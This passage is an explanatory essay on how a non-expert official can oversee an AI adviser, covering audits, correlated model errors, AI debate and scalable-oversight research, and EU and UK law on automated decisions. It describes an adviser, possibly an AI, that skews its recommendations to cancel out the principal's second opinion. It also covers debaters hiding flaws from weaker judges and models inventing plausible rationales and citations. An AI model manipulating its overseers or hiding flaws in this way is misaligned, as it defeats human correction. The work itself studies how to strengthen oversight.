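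None of these studies, logs or official papers measures how often a chatbot's advice becomes policy. Estimating that would require knowing at least what people asked, what answer they got and what they then proposed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology left users to decide how to use the government's own chatbot, according to its published record of the tool, *Redbox*. Departments told New Scientist that they did not keep civil servants' prompts to it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). Jon Baines, the law firm's data protection specialist, found this surprising and said that good practice could call for keeping such records even where the law did not. Journalists therefore could not see what thousands of officials had asked the government's chatbot, although they could read part of a minister's exchanges with a commercial one.

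The government's AI incubator retired the Redbox code in December 2025, and a ministerial letter listed the tool among several pilots that the technology department had closed, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*. The business department kept its own version, which it had developed for two years for civil servants who handle sensitive material, and renamed it DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that this version had already diverged substantially from the original. A study of the original Redbox would therefore be weak evidence about the tool those officials use now.

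### Testing language models on Romanian bills

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested whether language models can identify why a government wants a law, which is useful to know if officials are going to draft with them. The study used 15 Romanian legislative proposals, each with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. Lucau and Voicu gave six models a description of each change in the law, without the memorandum, and asked them to write the most likely explanation. Another language model then compared these explanations with the real memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5.

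Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness. Three Llama models, which anyone can download, scored between 3.75 and 4.0. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put a European Union directive into national law, but on bills with a particular political background they wrote plausible reasons that had no basis in fact.

The separate scores show how this can happen. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for getting specific facts right. It often gave the kind of argument a memorandum would contain, but with the wrong article numbers, dates or institutions. A legislator would find these mistakes hard to notice because the argument sounds familiar.

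Lucau and Voicu argue that ignorance of the context is a greater danger to legislators than a steady political lean. In the process they describe, a legislator with limited time relies on a model with limited knowledge, and another limited model checks the result. Their own scoring has this weakness, because a judge model trained on similar text may miss the same errors. A simpler measure, based on similarity in meaning between texts, did not separate the better models from the worse ones.

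The high scores are also weaker evidence of good advice than they seem. A memorandum gives the reasons that a bill's supporters chose to publish, so a model that reproduces it has defended the bill well but has not assessed whether to pass it. The real memoranda were on parliamentary websites, and the models may have been trained on some of them. Fifteen bills is a small sample, even though the researchers ran each model five times on each bill.

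The commissioner's standard repairs are like the routine bills, where general knowledge is enough. The hamlet whose residents refused to leave is more like the politically particular bills. A model without the local records could still write a convincing account of why the residents stayed.

### Invented references and the CRAFT principles

In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI because it contained invented references. Language models are known to produce realistic citations to works that don't exist. Checking whether a cited article exists takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of AI policy. The failure to do this raises doubts about whether anyone did the checks that take longer, such as confirming that a real article supports the claim it is cited for.

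Invented references are in one way the easiest error to deal with, because an outsider can prove they are false. It is much harder to show that a policy cites only real studies but leaves out those that contradict it. If the flood adviser cited an inspection report that did not exist, the commissioner could discover the mistake by asking for the file, but this would not reveal that the adviser had left out three real reports about the same levee.

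Researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa have proposed rules for using language models in policymaking. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, name five principles:

- *Control*: officials decide what they will use the model for, choose the system and its data deliberately, and remain able to do the work without it.
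- *Rigour*: they treat everything the model produces as unverified until they have checked it against original sources and human expertise.
- *Accountability*: a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
- *Fairness*: officials work out which groups or views the model has probably under-represented and look for evidence about them elsewhere.
- *Transparency*: they disclose how they used the model, in more detail when it contributed to the substance than when it only corrected the language.

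Fourie and colleagues compare a language model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of a correct number. Following their own rule on disclosure, they report that a language model helped them collect and combine material, wrote the first draft of their summary table and helped with the final editing. They state that they verified all the facts and sources.

The principles are advice from a policy brief, and Fourie and colleagues did not test whether following them improves policy. Applying the rule on rigour to every citation would have exposed the invented references in the South African draft. That rule is less useful for finding omissions. The rule on fairness is more useful for this, but officials must know enough about the subject to guess what is missing.

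Accountability has a similar difficulty. Making the commissioner answerable for a levee decision gives her a reason to check the advice, but not the time or knowledge to do it. Fourie and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that accountability becomes possible only where control and rigour are already in place. For the flood region, control would mean keeping engineers who could read the gauge records and plan the repairs if the adviser were switched off. The region would have to pay them every year, including the many years when nobody had reason to complain about the adviser's recommendations.

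## How a principal can check an adviser who knows more

A commissioner who cannot judge a recommendation can sometimes judge something simpler, such as whether a sample of past decisions was sound or whether a rival adviser has found a flaw in the argument. These checks still require her or somebody she trusts to know something about levees or the advisers.

### Random audits

The commissioner can check the cases the adviser settles without referring them to her by having an engineer work through a random sample from the beginning. Suppose the adviser settles 1,000 repair decisions a year and gets 30 of them wrong. Each draw has a 97 per cent chance of being a correct decision, so the chance that n draws all miss the errors is 0.97 to the power n. With 99 draws, this falls just below 5 per cent, which gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If she never draws the same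 case twice, 94 draws are enough.

The number is roughly three divided by the error rate, so it rises as errors become rarer. The table assumes a very large pool of cases.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Checks needed if the auditor recognises every error | Checks needed if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 3% | 99 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,996 |
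| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If the adviser settled only 1,000 cases and got three wrong, she would still have to check 631 of them.

At €2,000 a check, 99 checks cost €198,000, while the roughly three errors she can expect to find would cost about €150,000 in total. The audit can still be worth the money if one error leads her to a cause shared by others, such as the contractor who copied old inspection results, because she can then recheck everything he signed. She learns less about how common errors are, since with three errors in 99 checks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to nearly 9 per cent.

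The commissioner needs no engineering knowledge to draw a sample, but the auditor needs a way to recognise errors without relying on the adviser. An engineer who rereads the contractor's forms will agree with the adviser every time, so somebody has to visit the levee. The commissioner should also draw the sample from the region's map of levees rather than the adviser's list of decisions, since the list omits any levee the adviser never considered.

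Checking only the final answer can miss a bad method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes a biology laboratory that tested AI agents on data about fruit flies. One agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists noticed the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A flood adviser that judged a whole river bank by its best-documented levee might likewise give correct answers for years despite its bad method.

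Reviewing the steps takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Ninety-nine audits of that length would mean reading over 700,000 words. Passi and Singh also warn that a model's account of its own reasoning is often incomplete or wrong, so the auditor cannot safely rely on the system for a summary.

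### A second adviser with the opposite lean

Asking a second adviser is cheaper than an audit, but whether it helps the principal depends on the advisers' biases. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, extended Crawford and Sobel's problem to two experts who both know the facts and advise the principal one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. For example, if one engineer would spend 0.1 above the need and another 0.2 above it, the principal can do no better than to listen only to the first, with an expected loss of 0.031.

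If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. Suppose the town's engineer wants higher levees than the commissioner does, and an engineer hired by the farmers wants lower ones. When the town's engineer exaggerates, the farmers' engineer gains by contradicting him, whereas a colleague who also wanted high levees would gain by agreeing. So if the farmers' engineer accepts a figure, the commissioner has some reason to think that the height the town needs is not much lower.

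Krishna and Morgan also proved that experts never reveal everything they know in equilibrium if each speaks only once, but full disclosure may become possible if they can answer each other. The principal needs even less skill when she can verify the evidence. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between sufficiently opposed parties can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the choice she would have made with full information.

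This check works only if the commissioner knows which way each adviser leans. That is often easier to learn than how clay banks fail, because she can ask who pays each adviser. But Krishna and Morgan's experts are equally well informed, while in the flood region only the AI system knows the archive. The farmers' engineer would need access to the archive and enough time to find the files the system left out.

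### Second opinions from language models

A principal can get a second informed opinion from another vendor's AI system, but the evidence suggests that this opinion may not be independent of the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

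Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. The commissioner therefore cannot assume that two systems are independent because they come from different vendors.

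Correlated errors also undermine the use of one model to audit another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because errors they shared with the key counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

A larger panel does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but the vote could not be used to tell which one. By comparison, if 15 advisers erred independently and were each right 70 per cent of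 the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts. He asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3. If three advisers' errors are of similar size, averaging their forecasts reduces the error about as much as averaging forecasts from 1.2 independent advisers when the correlation is 0.77, and from 2.1 when it is 0.2.

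Part of that correlation comes from how Spiro measured errors. He subtracted the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast, so an event that nobody could have predicted makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models are also old, though Kim and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect better ones to err more independently. Forecasters on Metaculus, the prediction site where Spiro got his questions, had about half the average squared error of the best model. They may have been able to follow the news while each question was open, which the models could not do. That gives the commissioner a reason to choose a second source with different information, such as lock keepers and mayors, over another model that has read the same files.

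### How people read agreement and disagreement

Even if her advisers are independent, the commissioner has to know how far to trust their agreement. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that even ideal advisers can disagree. Suppose each of three independent advisers is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. They will disagree in 48 per cent of cases, and when they are unanimous they will be right 98.5 per cent of the time. Three copies of one adviser will always be unanimous but will still be right only 80 per cent of the time, so a panel that never disagrees should worry her more than one that often does.

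*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a study in which 348 people made predictions, such as whether a person with a given job and education earned more than $50,000 a year. They recorded their own prediction and then saw the advice of one, three or five simple AI programs, each of which was right 70 per cent of the time. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five did no better than three. Participants relied too much on panels that mostly agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

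In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from a system that assessed both photographs and technical details. Some participants saw only the overall advice, and others also saw the two assessments behind it. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments matched. Participants who saw matching assessments still followed the advice more often, while those who saw conflicting ones did not change their decisions.

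Telling the commissioner that "the gauges and the satellite images agree" could therefore persuade her without making errors any easier to spot. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability. The designers can state this only if they have measured how often the system is wrong when its sources conflict.

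### When the adviser expects a second opinion

An adviser who knows the principal will ask somebody else can change what he tells her. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI assistant. The adviser does not know whether she will, but he can predict what the assistant would tell her, perhaps by asking the same product. He chooses his recommendation to bring her final decision as close as possible to his target.

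Suppose the commissioner's engineer wants her to raise a levee by 60 centimetres, and the assistant would recommend 40. Her own guess is 60. If she consults both, she takes a weighted average in which her guess counts once, the engineer's figure four times and the assistant's five times. If the engineer recommends 60, she settles on 50. If he is certain that she will ask the assistant, he recommends 85, which brings the average to 60. If he thinks there is an even chance that she will ask, his best recommendation is 65, and she settles on 52 if she asks and 64 if she does not.

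His figure of 85 completely cancels out her second opinion. This protects her if the levee really needs 60 centimetres and the assistant is wrong. If 60 is only what he prefers, it defeats the purpose of asking anyone else. She cannot tell from the numbers which is the case. The adviser in this model could also be an AI system, such as the department's own, designed to make the same adjustment.

In the model, the adviser gets exactly the decision he wants if the client always consults the assistant or never does. He fails to get it only when he is unsure whether the client will consult the assistant. The commissioner would keep more control by seeking second opinions irregularly, from people whose answers the adviser cannot predict. The result assumes that she never suspects the adviser, but a recommendation of 85 centimetres might well make her suspicious.

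Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people. When participants received recommendations from two AI systems, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgement. A simple policy of shifting one recommendation to offset the other's error made final forecasts more accurate on average, though errors remained. The experiment did not test whether people notice when an adviser shifts a recommendation to serve his own ends.

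### Debate before a judge who knows less

Krishna and Morgan's point about letting experts answer each other has a counterpart in AI research. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to win debates in front of a human judge who knows less than either. The systems argue for opposing answers and take turns to reply, and the judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because the opponent can lead the judge to the one step where the argument fails. A long dispute about flood risk might narrow to whether a contractor rebuilt a certain river bank in 1998, and the commissioner could settle that by asking for the invoice.

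In the first test, the judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4 per cent of digits from random pixels and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of opposing written arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 Michael, Mahdi and colleagues held longer written debates between people who had read a story, with judges who had not read it. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

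Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2024 with language models as the debaters. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent without help. The judges could see which quotations from the story were genuine, which gave them some firm evidence. Also in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker language models as judges. These judges did better with debate than with a single adviser in every type of task, but they reliably did better than they would have unaided only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. Results were mixed when the judge was instead worse at the subject, such as mathematics. The commissioner lacks some of the adviser's information and also knows less about the subject.

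In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about Covid-19 and climate change rather than on stories, with judges who held strong views. They report that judges were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate after hearing two opposing AI systems than after talking to one. Debate also helped sceptical judges who began with the wrong answer, though it helped those with mainstream beliefs more.

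Results are worse when the judge is much less capable than the system it supervises. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured capability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points stronger should win about ten games in eleven. The paper estimated that at that gap, even with the best arrangement of intermediate supervisors, supervision would succeed in 51.7 per cent of debates and in 10 per cent of games where the stronger system tried to hide a flaw in computer code. These figures come from curves fitted to games between language models, so they are a rough guide to how a person would do.

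A debater may also win with an argument too long for anyone to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe how a dishonest debater could break a false claim into many steps, knowing that one is wrong but that an honest opponent cannot find it in a reasonable time. They propose another form of debate that avoids this in theory, under certain assumptions. There is also a practical worry, because participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues hardly noticed when an AI system's factual claims were false.

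The commissioner could still easily use a simple version. Before she approves an expensive repair, she could have another copy of the system search the archive for reasons not to do it, then let the first copy reply. If the original briefing omitted three inspection reports, the opposing copy would be looking for that kind of evidence. But both copies will believe the contractor's false forms, so neither will catch the error that matters.

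### Disclosure and the choice of an adviser

The region could try to choose a better adviser instead of checking recommendations. A buyer who cannot tell good systems from bad ones faces what economists call a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built such a market in *When Life Gives You AI* and varied what buyers could see.

The 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each one, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. In the researchers' model, a good system was right 90 per cent of the time and a bad one, called a lemon, 15 per cent, while participants working alone would be right about 55 per cent of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw no information about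 the systems. Others saw each system's test accuracy, but a third of the lemons had excellent test scores and failed in use because their training data was poor. Another group, with nine lemons, also saw the quality of the data and could identify the good system with certainty.

The table shows how often a delegated decision should be right on these assumptions.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Picking at random | Picking among systems with high test accuracy |
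|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

Somebody who is right 55 per cent of the time on her own should therefore always delegate when there are three lemons. When there are six, she should delegate only if she can see test accuracy, and when there are nine, only if she can also see data quality.

Participants followed this benchmark only loosely. Those who saw no information delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Their estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. Seeing test accuracy did not change how often people delegated, but it did help them choose better systems. Out of ten decisions, it gave them about 1.2 more correct answers with three lemons and 0.8 more with six. With nine, the gain was too small to be reliable.

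The group that could identify the good system delegated only 57.7 per cent of its decisions. As a result, the average participant got about five fewer answers right out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as explanations. The group had only 30 people, and each correct answer earned them about ten pence, so the exact figure is only a rough guide.

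The commissioner can use such a label without understanding flood models, but only if somebody has tested the system in conditions like hers. A system with excellent results on wide, slow rivers could perform badly on a steep one. She will also get far less feedback than the participants, who still learned little from theirs, so she should not be expected to discover through experience that the region bought a bad adviser.

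### Recording a view before seeing the advice

The commissioner can write down what she would decide before she opens the recommendation, mainly so that she thinks about the case before the advice can influence her. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first. These measures reduced reliance on wrong AI advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but participants liked them less.

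Answering before seeing the advice can also make people stubborn. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with an AI system's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. If a new commissioner guesses 20 centimetres and then defends her guess against forty years of records, guessing first has made her decision worse.

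A principal's record of her first views is useful even if they are poor guesses, because her successor or an auditor could use 100 of them to compute how much the adviser changed her decisions. If she has no view on a technical question, she should write that down too. For a choice such as whether to flood farmland to protect a town, she can record how much damage to farms she would accept, and later check whether the recommendation stays within that limit.

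She could apply the same rule to the people who report to her. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two managers who each know their local conditions and have their own preferences, and an AI assistant that has the overall forecast. It shows that the managers' reports can stay factual if the forecast is released after they report, in cases where releasing it earlier would lead them to distort their reports. A manager who has seen the forecast knows when a distorted report would help him get what he prefers. In the flood region, the commissioner would collect the lock keepers' readings before circulating the adviser's prediction. The paper is theoretical, and a lock keeper who reports before seeing a flood forecast may miss something the forecast would have prompted him to look for.

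### Staff, records and the power to act

Passi and Singh argue that a human overseer must be able to know what the system can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. In the AI agents they studied, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, and gave less attention to helping users understand the system's abilities and observe its actions. They point out that users need to be able to tell when to press a pause button for it to help them.

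The commissioner is in much the same position. She has control and can intervene by refusing to sign, but she sees only the briefings and knows little about where the system tends to fail. In a flood, she may also have only an hour to decide about the gates, while an audit would take weeks. So the region has to check the adviser in advance, for example by running it on past floods and comparing its recommendations with what happened.

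Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to the logs and a right to independent review before adopting these systems. They also want organisations to define what counts as an incident and name people with the authority, time and training to stop the system or have it run again. These proposals draw on fieldwork in one laboratory, where the overseers understood the science well enough to recognise a wrong method, and the region would first have to hire such people.

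Staff who stay longer than the commissioner can build up that knowledge. The United States Congress has such a body, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive and whose head serves a single 15-year term. A small inspection office in the flood region that checked 100 decisions a year would collect about 1,000 in a decade, enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching an error that occurs in 0.3 per cent of cases. A commissioner acting alone would collect 200. The office could also compare forecasts with floods that came after the commissioners who received those forecasts had left. It would have to keep separate records for each version of the adviser.

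Permanent inspectors would also know more than the commissioner, and in time they could gain the kind of hold over her that the Qing clerks had over their magistrates. It helps if the inspectors have no part in buying or running the AI system, so that they gain nothing by defending it. She could also occasionally bring in an outside engineer to repeat a few of their checks.

### What a commissioner can do in two years

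On her own, the commissioner can start recording her initial views in her first week and have a copy of the system argue against every large recommendation. She can also telephone a lock keeper or a mayor without warning the adviser. With a budget for 30 site visits, she can probably discover whether one decision in ten is wrong, but not whether one in a hundred is. She can choose which sites to visit, so she should begin with the levees whose failure would drown people.

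The region needs a lasting institution to find rare errors, measure a 10 per cent bias in the adviser's figures, and test new versions before anyone relies on them. The contract has to grant access to the vendor's logs, but the region may have signed it before the principal took office. Her short term gives her little reason to pay for any of this. The region would therefore do better to fund the inspectors separately from her budget and to let neither her nor the adviser choose which levees they visit.

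## When the law treats a recommendation as the decision

A region does not have to hire permanent inspectors or record its commissioner's first views unless a law requires it. Some laws impose safeguards on automated decisions. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, for example, people can often demand human review of important decisions made about them by software. These safeguards usually don't apply if a human formally makes the decision, so an organisation could avoid them by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. Courts and legislators therefore have to say when the employee's involvement counts as a human decision.

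Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, observes that fully and partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination, because employees may just follow the recommendation. A law that covers only full automation therefore fails to protect many of the people it should, unless courts are willing to examine whether the employee who signed the decision did more than follow the recommendation.

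### The credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case on it is the SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts.

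SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the authority to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22.

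The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a computed probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The score was therefore an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

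The court also wanted to close a gap that would have left OQ with nobody both required and able to explain her score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, since it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In effect, the court treated the party with real authority as a decision-maker, even though the bank had the formal authority.

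SCHUFA's scoring could still be legal. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring, as the law firm Michalsons explains. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use scores, not how they produce them.

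### Evidence of strong reliance

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, points out that the outcome depended on a finding of fact. The CJEU took that finding from the Wiesbaden court and set no percentage of its own. Another court could therefore reach the opposite result about the same score if the lender used it differently. A credit agency's legal duties now depend partly on how its clients use its scores, which it may not know.

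"Almost all cases" also refers only to people with low scores. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 100 have scores below its threshold. It refuses 97 of those 100, and it refuses 300 of the other 900 for other reasons. Its decisions match the score in 697 cases (97 refusals and 600 approvals), or about 70 per cent, yet a low score almost guarantees refusal. So a bank could not disprove strong reliance by pointing to its overall agreement rate.

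The score may not have caused the 97 refusals, however, since the bank might have refused the same people based on its own records. Comparing applicants just below and just above the threshold would give better evidence. If the bank refuses 97 per cent of those just below and 35 per cent of those just above, the score probably explains most of the difference, because the two groups are otherwise much alike. A written rule requiring staff to refuse anyone below the threshold would show the same thing without statistics.

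Courts have since applied the judgment outside lending. In December 2023, two weeks after the judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered an algorithm that the public employment service had developed to estimate job seekers' chances and sort them into three groups. A lower court had accepted that counsellors would make the final decision, but the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for it to establish how far their decisions would depend on the computed result. This extends the CJEU's reasoning to cases where the software and the officials belong to the same agency. The gap that worried the CJEU is smaller there because the agency can obtain the information it needs to explain the result. Polish counsellors' acceptance of 99.4 per cent of proposed profiles would have been strong evidence in such a case, though a court would also have had to consider how they chose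 the answers.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what a person can learn once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

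Other rulings and guidance focus on the human reviewer. In April 2023, before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement hardly more than symbolic. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

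These tests would cover only a few of the flood commissioner's decisions, because the GDPR applies only to the processing of personal data. Suppose the adviser ranks households for rescue by boat, using residents' ages, illnesses and past refusals to leave, and the commissioner almost always signs the ranking unchanged. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the ranking is probably the decision, so the region would need a legal basis for it and would have to explain it to the residents. Article 22 would not apply to the recommendation to raise a levee by 60 centimetres, because it doesn't concern any particular person, even though a mistake could drown the residents of a whole street.

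### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates the system whether or not its output counts as a decision. Article 14 requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system, decline to use it in a particular case, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

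Article 14 also names automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must be able to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Such a requirement is unusual in a statute, but it would do little for the commissioner, who could be fully aware that she defers to the adviser and still be unable to check its advice.

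Article 26 could help her more. It requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A region whose only overseer had no engineering training would struggle to comply. The region could comply by appointing a qualified engineer, but the commissioner could still sign the decisions and know no more than before.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers her adviser. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not mention flood defence. The list does include systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services, so it may cover the ranking of households for rescue. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, such as those that perform only a preparatory task.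 A vendor might argue that its adviser merely prepares the commissioner's decisions, much as SCHUFA said of its scores. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals.

These duties do not yet apply. The rules for the listed uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A commissioner appointed in October 2026 would serve the first fourteen months of her two-year term before Article 14 applied to any of her systems.

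### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Since 5 February 2026, the new Article 22C has required safeguards for significant decisions of this kind (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). People must be able to receive information about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are not required if the human involvement was meaningful, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

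The same case can therefore have different outcomes under the British test and the SCHUFA test. Suppose a loan officer spends ten minutes considering each file with a low score and refuses 97 per cent of those applicants. The lender draws strongly on the score, so in the EU the score may count as a decision. In the United Kingdom, a court might find that the officer's involvement was meaningful and that the applicants have no rights under Article 22C. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them because it came after the country left the EU.

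The Act does not settle whether a person is meaningfully involved if she has time and authority but cannot judge what she reads. A commissioner who studies the household ranking for an hour might pass the test even if her review makes no difference to the result. Ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asks for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It also reports that people often do not know that AI has affected a decision about them. Someone unaware of AI's role is unlikely to ask whether the official's involvement was meaningful.

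### The duty to make inquiries

Huq argues that English common law partly fills the gap that Article 22C leaves. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council. The newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but it had little time to choose the next year's pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out its predecessor's scheme for comprehensive schools, which do not select.

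Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, so his order was unlawful.

Huq argues that this duty, applied to AI, covers more than the facts of the case. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation should also make reasonable inquiries about whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much she must ask depends on the statute and on how much she relies on the system. The duty would cover decisions that data protection law leaves out, since it applies to decisions about levees as well as loans.

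The duty is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that what to investigate is mainly up to the authority. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. In 2019 the Court of Appeal added that the information matters more when the official has wider discretion.

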